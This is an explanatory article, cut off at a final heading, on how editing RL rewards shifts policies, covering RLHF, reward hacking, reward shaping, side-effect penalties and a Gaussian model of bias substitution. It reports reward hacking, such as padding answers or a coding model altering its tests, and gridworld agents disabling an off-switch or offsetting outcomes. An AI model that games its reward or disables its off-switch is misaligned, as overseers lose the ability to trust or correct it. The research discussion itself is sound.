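# Why Penalising One Behaviour in a Reward Creates New Biases, and Why Reward Scores Diverge from Performance

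## Learned rewards, penalties and what training optimises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. When the score turns out to favour behaviour the developers did not want, they often subtract points for that behaviour and train the model again.

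Long-windedness is a common target. Scores learned from human ratings often rise with the length of an answer, and chatbots that train on such scores become wordy. One remedy is to charge for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this with the formula

new score = old score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

A token is a word or a piece of one, and the number λ (lambda) determines how many points are deducted per token. At λ = 4, an answer of 200 tokens loses 8 points and an answer of 150 tokens loses 6. The chatbot's answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident. Any edit of this kind leaves open what else about the answers changes and whether the reward's own score would reveal it.

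### Policies, rewards and reward models

A policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The true reward R(x, y) is how good that response is by the designers' standard. The true return is the average true reward over the policy's own responses, and training is meant to increase it.

Nobody can write down R in full for a task like helping people with whatever they ask. Training therefore maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for R. Sometimes the proxy is a simple rule that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Even this is only a proxy, because the true reward would also cover whether the reasoning was complete and sound, as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) notes. No such program exists for qualities such as clarity or tact, so the score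 has to come from people.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) instead of text.

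A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to the judgements. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. In practice that means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the pairs.

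The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt does not change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that it does not change the ideal policy either. A raw reward score, such as an average of 12, therefore means little unless one knows what other responses to the same prompts would have scored.

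### The objective and its optimum

Developers rarely maximise the proxy reward alone. When they do, the language model often drifts into nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference model it started from. For each prompt, training then tries to maximise

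(expected proxy reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and a policy without the penalty can end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

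This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this result as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. The same formula applies to learned rewards and rewards from an automatic checker, since only the source of r differs.

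If the proxy score is the true reward plus an error, r = R + e, the solution gives the ideal policy that a perfect score would have produced, except that each response's probability is multiplied by exp(e ÷ β) before rescaling. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out, but the effect of uneven errors grows quickly with their size. With β = 0.5, overrating one response by a single point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored rival by about 7, and overrating it by two points multiplies them by about 55. Halving β has the same effect on this factor as doubling the error. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this exponential factor governs how much true reward a policy loses by training on the proxy. The policy loses true reward only where the overrated responses are worse than the ones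 they displace.

Rare responses matter most here. Suppose the reference model gives some response once in 10,000 tries, and the proxy wrongly scores it five points above all the alternatives, which tie. With β = 0.5 the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the ideal policy gives that response about 69% of the time. Suppose also that the developers had first tested the reward on an audit set, a fixed collection of 1,000 responses drawn from the reference model. The chance that this set included the bad response is about one in ten. The reward could therefore have scored every response in the audit set correctly and still have produced a policy that gives the bad response most of the time.

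The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β, so it pushes the policy further from the reference model. Lamparth and colleagues therefore conclude that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies. A test that only counts correct rankings gives both models the same score, which is one reason reward-model accuracy is a weak guide to the trained policy.

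### Best-of-N selection and group-relative training

Nobody computes π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers use methods that approximate it.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest method. The model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model does not change, and a larger N means stronger selection for whatever the reward model scores highly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence, closer than the training methods they compared. But it takes a lot of computation, needing almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the far end of their range.

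*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm for updating the model. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses (64 in the original work). The algorithm scores each response, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, while also applying a KL penalty. Under a length penalty, a response of middling quality can therefore score above average just because the others in its group were longer.

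The exponential formula is only an approximation for GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the policy that GRPO settles on and found a different formula, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and because its penalty in effect measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Changing both restores the exponential form. The division also cancels any change in the overall scale of the reward, so the earlier point about doubling every score does not apply to the reward term of standard GRPO. But a response still gains probability when it scores higher than the responses it is compared with, and an overrated response still gains more than it should.

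### Penalties and constraints

A penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when an unwanted behaviour appears. If c(x, y) measures the behaviour, the new reward is r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y), where the weight λ stays fixed during training. The length penalty and the KL penalty both have this form. In the KL penalty, c measures how far the model departs from the reference model, and the weight is β.

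A constraint sets a limit instead. The developers ask for the highest expected reward among policies whose average c is no more than some amount d, for example an average length of 150 tokens. The usual way to enforce this is the Lagrangian form, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

(expected reward) − λ × (average c − d)

With a constraint, λ changes during training. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and the behaviour is penalised more heavily. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. Developers therefore choose how much of the behaviour to allow, instead of choosing a fixed penalty and finding out after training how much of the behaviour remains.

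Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that, for a limit on KL divergence, the constrained problem and the fixed-weight problem have the same solutions when the weight is right. The same holds for a limit on average length, at least for an idealised policy that can take any set of probabilities. With a constraint, developers don't have to guess λ, and training stops penalising a behaviour once it has fallen far enough. A constraint doesn't protect against side effects on other traits, because some fixed penalty would have produced the same final policy.

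The formula for the optimum also shows where such side effects come from. Adding the length penalty multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−λ × tokens ÷ (100 × β)) and rescales. With λ and β both equal to 1, every extra 100 tokens divides a response's probability by about 2.7 relative to other responses. The relative odds of two responses of equal length stay the same. So at the exact optimum, the penalty changes other traits only to the extent that they are associated with length among the responses the policy would otherwise have given. Many are, because caveats, expressions of doubt, worked steps and second thoughts all take up words, so a policy that moves towards short answers moves towards answers with fewer of them.

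### Why a learned score rarely matches the intent

The reward model seldom matches the true reward exactly. If it did, there would be little to correct. Better engineering would remove only some of the reasons for the mismatch.

Casper and colleagues stress that many different reward functions can fit the same preference judgements, even with unlimited data. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless, such as ten points added to every response to a prompt, but others are not. If the more thorough answer was also the longer one in every pair people judged, a reward model that counts words would predict the judgements as well as one that measures thoroughness. The two models would differ only on long, empty answers and short, complete ones, which are missing from the data but which training the policy is quite likely to produce.

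Useful and useless traits also occur together in real data, though less extremely. Length, confident phrasing and agreement with the user each carry some information about quality, and Lamparth and colleagues emphasise that such traits are also correlated with one another. Casper and colleagues give confidence as an example: if the base model tends to sound confident when it is right, the reward model will learn to reward confidence, and training will reinforce the tone whether or not the answer is correct. A trait like this is called a spurious feature, because the proxy rewards it although it adds nothing to the true reward. Correlation between traits also makes it awkward to remove length from the reward, since the reward model was partly using length to detect thoroughness.

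The people who provide the judgements also disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three large projects in which annotators agreed with one another or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Choosing between two responses at random would produce 50% agreement. Standard training treats the disagreement as noise around one shared opinion, so when people want different things, the majority's preference prevails. Annotators can also be unanimous and wrong, because they reward what they approve of and cannot penalise an error they don't notice.

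Comparisons record which response won, but not by how much. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. People always recognise the first as worth 1. They recognise the second as worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the rest they overlook its value and rate it 0. The second has an average rating of 4, but the first wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model will score the first higher. The Bradley–Terry formula can estimate the strength of a preference only from how consistently people choose one response over the other, which is hard to measure with one judgement per pair. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the gap between learned and true reward can grow without limit even when the reward model fits its data perfectly. This is a serious weakness because of how errors enter the exponential formula.

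Finally, the reward combines several aims into a single number. Designers want answers that are accurate, clear, safe and suitably brief, and they would weigh these aims differently for a medical question and a joke. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the reward model as a compression of rich human values, and treats reward hacking as the inevitable result of optimising the compressed version. "Inevitable" may be too strong for modest amounts of training. But the compression still lets a gain in tone offset a fall in accuracy, and anyone who sees only the total would miss both changes.

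Averaging several reward models reduces some of their errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average converges on the true reward when the individual errors are independent and balance out. Reward models built from the same base model or data tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that harm the intended task or do nothing for it. The term does not imply that the model intends to cheat. A chatbot that pads its answers because padding scores well is hacking its reward, and so is a coding model that alters the tests it is supposed to pass. Casper and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that proxies immune to hacking are very rare in complex environments.

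Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true performance falls. Typically both rise at first, because the easiest ways to score higher are real improvements. Later those improvements run out, and further gains in the proxy reward come from its errors. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may score just as highly on new prompts, because its skill at earning the proxy reward carries over to them. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model will not catch the problem.

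A stronger KL penalty delays overoptimisation but slows progress, and developers can also stop training early. Developers who use either remedy assume that the proxy stays the same and that the danger comes from optimising it too far. Adding a length penalty changes the proxy, and the new one may have errors in different places. The true return can then fall even with moderate training, and a stopping point that was safe under the old reward may no longer be safe.

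## Shaping rewards and side-effect penalties in simple agents

Researchers found side effects of editing a reward long before language models, in agents so simple that a reader can work out by hand what the edited reward favours. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

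Balancing alone was hard to learn. Randløv (1998) explains in a Danish magazine article on the work, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, that the program received the bicycle's lean and handlebar angle, with their rates of change. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight, and its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. The longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres, and the program needed about 500 falls to learn to balance. A program at that early stage will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident, so a reward given only at the goal would give it almost nothing to learn from.

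The usual remedy is shaping, which means adding small rewards for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

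The program had learned the behaviour that earned the most reward. Suppose each step closer to the goal earns 1 point and a step away earns nothing. On a loop with two steps closer and two steps away, the bicycle collects 2 points per lap and ends up where it began. If the goal is ten steps away and worth 100 points, riding straight there earns 110 points. Circling earns more than that after 56 laps, and the bicycle can keep circling forever. Subtracting points for every step doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Klassen's version, every step loses 1 point and every forward step earns a bonus of 3, so one step forward and one step back still gains 1 point overall.

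Parr (2024) gives a similar example in the lecture *Shaping*, where a football robot earns points for getting the ball. The robot can learn to touch the ball repeatedly without ever trying to score.

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's reward is easily fixed by subtracting 1 point for each step away from the goal, so that the four-step loop earns 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalised this fix into a rule for adding rewards without changing the optimal policy, and proved that no other rule guarantees this in every environment.

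Their setting is an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions. A state is a full description of the situation, such as the bicycle's position and lean. The discount factor γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value, and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

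F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that any other extra reward for moves between states changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

A natural potential for the bicycle is minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, a loop on which the distance goes 10, 9, 8, 9, 10 has potentials of −10, −9, −8, −9 and −10. The extra rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. The extra rewards on any other loop also sum to zero, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves.

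The same cancellation proves the first half of the theorem for any γ. Over a ride through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

After T steps, every term cancels against a neighbour except −Φ(s₀) and γ^T × Φ(s_T). If the ride never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the second term shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

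Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common misreading of this result. When γ is below 1, a single lap can still earn reward, and only the total over the whole run is fixed. With γ = 0.9, for instance, a bicycle standing still ten steps from the goal earns 1 point at every step, which adds up to 10 when discounted over an endless run. A bicycle that rides to the goal and stays there also collects 10, so the shaping reward doesn't favour standing still.

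If runs can end, the potential must also be the same at every possible ending, and designers normally set it to zero there. Otherwise an agent whose bicycle fell over close to the goal would keep the shaping reward for getting that far, and it could gain by choosing where to fall.

The other half of the theorem is that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy for some environment and original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves this by comparing the total extra reward that different routes collect. If all routes from any given state collected the same total, one could define Φ(s) as minus that total, and the extra reward for each move would be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So if an extra reward does not have the potential form, some state must have two routes leading from it with different totals. Suppose the agent chooses between those two routes,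 and the original reward is higher on the route with the lower extra total, by half the difference between the extra totals. The optimal policy takes that route under the original reward, but takes the other one once the designer adds the extra reward.

The phrase "in every environment" matters because a designer who knows exactly how one environment works may find other additions that do no harm there. The 1999 proof covered designers who know nothing about which moves are possible. Jenner and colleagues showed that partial knowledge often doesn't widen the choice of safe additions. For example, a designer who knows that the agent moves on a grid and cannot jump across it, but doesn't know where the walls are, can still rely only on potential-based additions.

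Extra rewards that don't change the optimal policy can still help the agent find it sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how valuable each state is. A bad potential therefore slows learning, just as bad initial estimates would.

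Developers usually penalise a behaviour because the current optimal policy includes it and they want that policy to change. A penalty in the potential form cannot change it. A penalty that does remove the behaviour lies outside the theorem, so its designers have no general guarantee about what else it will change. Such a penalty isn't necessarily harmful, but they have to check each case. The guarantee is no wider for a language model that gives one response per prompt, where the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is an amount that is the same for every response. Bahrpeyma adds that in reinforcement learning from human feedback the learned reward replaces the task reward, so the training signal contains no original reward whose optimal policy could be preserved.

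### Penalising change to the environment

Twenty years after the bicycle, researchers tried to write one penalty for a whole class of unwanted behaviour. An agent whose only task is to carry a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties on change in general:

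new reward = task reward − λ × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

They preferred a penalty to a strict constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, an agent forbidden from making any irreversible change could not break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

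The designer has to choose how to measure deviation. One simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

deviation = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

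Here reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent is already in s, decreases with the number of steps it needs to get from x to s, and is 0 if it can never get there. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Their agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the changes:

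penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, do nothing)

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that wedging a crate into a corner or breaking equipment interferes with so many goals that almost any sample will include some of them.

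### Interference and offsetting

The baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the penalty also applies to changes the agent didn't cause. The agent can then reduce its penalty by stopping events it had nothing to do with, a failure that Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

The test is set in a small sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can never return to the starting state. An agent penalised for losing that ability therefore has a reason to knock the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

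Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalised for letting it happen. But this baseline creates a different problem, offsetting. In the vase test, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every remaining step of the 20-step run. The agent therefore scores highest by taking the vase off, collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

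Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In a third test, a box was in the agent's way. The shortest route to the goal pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route left it where the agent could still move it. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 runs and repeated the training with 20 random seeds. They scored the agents on what the designers wanted, and the agents never observed this score. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the unwanted one. The results below are for the version of relative reachability that counts more distant states as harder to reach.

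| Test | No penalty | Change from starting state | Change from doing nothing throughout | Change from doing nothing for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |

The penalty worked in the box test with every baseline. In the other two tests, the agent mostly behaved well without a penalty, and adding one with the wrong baseline caused a failure that had hardly occurred without it. A poorly chosen penalty weight does not explain this, because the researchers tried eight values of the weight λ between 0.1 and 300 for every penalty and test, and kept the one with the best true score. Real designers usually can't do this because they rarely have the true score.

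A smaller penalty weight could not help because the task reward gave the agent no reason to avoid the unwanted behaviour. Both routes in the sushi test were equally long, and the agent in the vase test had no more reward to earn after the rescue. When several options earn the same task reward, even a tiny penalty determines which one the agent chooses. Rewards for language models also score many different responses equally, and a new penalty can determine which of them the model gives.

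The simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, did not make the agent interfere by taking the sushi, even when the baseline was the starting state. This was only because the agent could not return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect its choices. The same measure scored 0 in the box test with every baseline.

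### The stepwise baseline and its limits

Turner and colleagues proposed the fix in the last column of the table, the stepwise baseline. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing at that step only, starting from the current state. The sushi moves along the belt either way, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone. A rescued vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives a penalty for the rescue only once. Putting the vase back on the belt would add a new penalty.

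To apply that last penalty, the agent has to look ahead. Just after it puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still intact. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline for that step also contains a vase about to break. The agent therefore has to simulate doing nothing for several more steps from both the actual state and the baseline, and compare the outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline in a revision of their paper and extended the comparison over all later steps.

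Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time, in five gridworlds. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points for causing a side effect, but it couldn't see the deduction. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests. It blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, and put the vase back when the baseline was doing nothing. An ordinary agent without a penalty passed both of those tests and failed the other three.

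The off-switch test also showed that it matters whether a penalty counts gains in ability or only losses. Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas the attainable-utility penalty counts both. An agent that is about to be switched off can keep nearly all its options by disabling the switch, which is a large gain compared with doing nothing. When Turner and colleagues counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch because doing so incurred no penalty. Counting gains as well prevented this, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also discourages an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

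Setting the penalty weight λ too high stops the agent from completing its task. In these tests, reaching the goal ends the run, and after that the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1 before weighting, and the net reward is 1 − λ. At the usual setting of λ = 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing. With λ above 1, the net reward is negative, and the agent never reached the goal.

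Delayed effects also remained a problem for agents that could not simulate the future. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays switched on. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250 points, so the penalty for disabling the off-switch should be about 250. But the estimate for doing nothing assumes that the agent could still disable the switch one step later, so it is 249, and the penalty is only the difference of 1. This is why the version of the method without a simulator failed the off-switch test.

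Even with a perfect simulator, the stepwise baseline works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent did nothing at any point, the car would crash and spill the coffee, so the agent is not penalised for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define the equivalent for every task. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which is possible only in very small worlds.

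Researchers still use the idea behind these experiments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies it to supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. The method replaces the Q-values with any scoring function the developers choose, and it adjusts λ while the system is running instead of fixing it beforehand. A statistical technique called conformal calibration then limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This addresses the difficulty of choosing λ, which in the gridworlds required knowing the true score. But the limit applies only to outcomes that developers count as undesirable, so it would not cover a new failure such as interference unless they were already counting it.

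## A solvable model of removing one bias from a reward

The agents in the gridworlds had only a few possible actions, and a penalty made them choose one route over another. A language model's responses vary by degree in many traits at once, and some of those traits tend to occur together. In an appendix, Lamparth and colleagues analyse a simple case of this kind, in which each response consists of three numbers and a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of correcting the reward.

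### Three traits and two rewards

The three numbers can stand for a response's length, confidence and quality. Each one counts standard deviations from the reference model's average, so a length of 0 is typical and a length of −1 is shorter than about 84% of responses. The two rewards are

true reward = w × quality

proxy reward = a × length + b × confidence + w × quality

The proxy gives quality its proper weight, so its only errors are the terms for two spurious features, length and confidence.

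The reference model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in all three traits. Length has a correlation of ρ (rho) with confidence and of s with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix Σ (sigma) collects these numbers:

| | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | ρ | s |
| Confidence | ρ | 1 | 0 |
| Quality | s | 0 | 1 |

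With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescales. Let y be the three traits of a response and c the three weights (a, b, w). The reference probability is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y), and the reward adds cᵀy ÷ β to the exponent. Completing the square gives

−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + cᵀy ÷ β = −½ (y − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − m) + constant, where m = Σc ÷ β

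The optimal policy is therefore the same bell curve with its centre moved from zero to m. Training changes the average of each trait but not the spread or the correlations. Written out, the new averages are

mean length = (a + ρb + sw) ÷ β

mean confidence = (ρa + b) ÷ β

mean quality = (sa + w) ÷ β

Each trait rises because of its own weight in the reward, and also rises or falls with the weights of the traits correlated with it.

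Removing the length bias means deleting the term a × length from the reward. Mean length then changes by −a ÷ β, mean confidence by −ρa ÷ β and mean quality by −sa ÷ β. The true return is w times mean quality, so it changes by −saw ÷ β.

### A worked example

Suppose a, b and w are all 1 and β is 4. Longer responses tend to be less confident, with ρ = −0.5, perhaps because they have room for caveats. They also tend to be slightly better, with s = 0.3. Under the original reward, mean confidence is (−0.5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.125, and the other averages are calculated the same way.

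| | Original reward | Length term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Mean confidence | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Mean quality (also the true return) | 0.325 | 0.25 |

Responses get shorter, as the developers wanted. But confidence doubles, although nobody touched the reward for confidence, and quality falls by almost a quarter.

The length term had been limiting confidence. The proxy gave 1 point for each unit of confidence, but more confident responses were usually shorter, which reduced the length reward by an average of half a point per unit of confidence. The net incentive was therefore half a point per unit, and removing the length term raises it to the full point.

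The developers could not detect this from the reward alone. If they fit a regression to the scores, they find that the correction reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0 and left the other two weights at 1. The corrected reward also gives the new policy a higher score than the old one, 0.50 against 0.45, even though the true return has fallen from 0.325 to 0.25.

Mean length also ends up slightly below the reference model's average, even though the corrected reward contains no length term. This happens because rewarding confidence shortens responses more than rewarding quality lengthens them. To keep mean length at the reference average of zero, the developers would have to leave 0.2 of the original length weight in place. Removing a trait from the reward formula therefore requires a different correction from making the policy neutral about that trait.

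Only the correlations among the reference model's own responses matter. If ρ and s were both zero among these responses, deleting the length term would shorten responses and change nothing else, even if length and confidence were strongly correlated in the audit set. The same correction to the same reward can therefore work for one base model and fail for another. Lamparth and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem about reward tests based on this idea.

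### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies that training would produce with and without it. They check whether the average of any other spurious feature shifts, and whether the true return rises or falls. In the Gaussian model, when a and w are positive, ρ and s determine both results.

| Outcome | Confidence | True return | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
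| Success | no change | rises | ρ = 0, s < 0 |
| Success with a side shift | shifts | rises | ρ ≠ 0, s < 0 |
| Bias substitution | shifts | falls or stays the same | ρ ≠ 0, s ≥ 0 |
| Overcorrection | no change | falls | ρ = 0, s > 0 |
| No effect | no change | no change | ρ = 0, s = 0 |

The worked example is a case of bias substitution. A correction succeeds when longer responses tend to be worse, because the length term was pulling the policy away from quality. If a correction improves the true return but also shifts confidence, it is easy to mistake for a plain success, because the shift is visible only if confidence is measured.

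"No effect" is a slightly misleading name because it refers only to the other spurious features and the true return, not to the trait that the correction targets. Mean length still falls by a ÷ β, or 0.25 in the example, so users would notice shorter responses.

Three of the five outcomes require a correlation of exactly zero, which real data will almost never produce. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ignore changes too small to distinguish from sampling error. The result then depends on how many traits the developers measure. If they test ten independent traits that the correction didn't affect, each at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have shifted. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms because they would rather flag a harmless correction than miss a case of substitution.

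Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the trait it removes was useful. To tell these causes apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest removing only part of the term. If some partial correction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. In the Gaussian model, removing a fraction f of the length term changes the true return by −f × saw ÷ β, so any partial correction lowers it when s is positive. In the worked example, removing half of the length term would lower quality by 0.0375 and raise confidence by 0.0625.

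### When the audit set changes the outcome

So far the developers have known exactly which term to delete. In practice they have to estimate the weight on length by fitting a regression to the scores of an audit set. Any sufficiently varied audit set gives the correct weight if the proxy is a weighted sum of the three traits, but if the proxy is nonlinear, the estimate depends on which responses the audit set contains.

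Lamparth and colleagues show this by adding a term γ × length² to the proxy. With a and γ both equal to 1, the length part of the score is length + length². It falls until length reaches −0.5, then rises. A straight line will slope downwards if fitted to very short responses and upwards if fitted to typical ones.

The proxy, the true reward and the reference model stay fixed, with ρ = 0.3, s = 0.2 and β = 4, and only the average length of the audit set changes. The correction subtracts the estimated weight times length.

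| | Typical audit set (average length 0) | Short audit set (average length −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated length weight | 1.00 | −1.40 |
| Change in mean length | −0.50 | +0.70 |
| Change in mean confidence | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Change in true return | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Outcome | bias substitution | success with a side shift |

The correction changes direction when the average length of the audit set is about −0.35, where the estimated weight is zero and the correction has no effect. Below that point the estimated weight is negative, so subtracting it adds a reward for length.

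In the last column, the correction made responses longer, although it was meant to reduce a bias towards long responses. The true return rose only because longer responses happen to be better in this example. Developers who wanted shorter responses would not consider this a success. The classification labels the result favourably only because it does not check the target trait, response length.

Lamparth and colleagues also simulated the procedure, fitting reward models to 100,000 simulated preference samples and repeating each of eight settings 50 times. The average changes in confidence and true return matched the formulas to within 0.001, and every setting produced the predicted outcome. The simulation confirms the algebra but is not evidence about language models.

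With the curved proxy and γ = 1, an optimal policy exists only if the KL penalty β is greater than 2. With a weaker penalty, the squared term grows faster than the bell curve falls, so the policy could always score higher by moving to more extreme lengths.

### A correction also changes the scale

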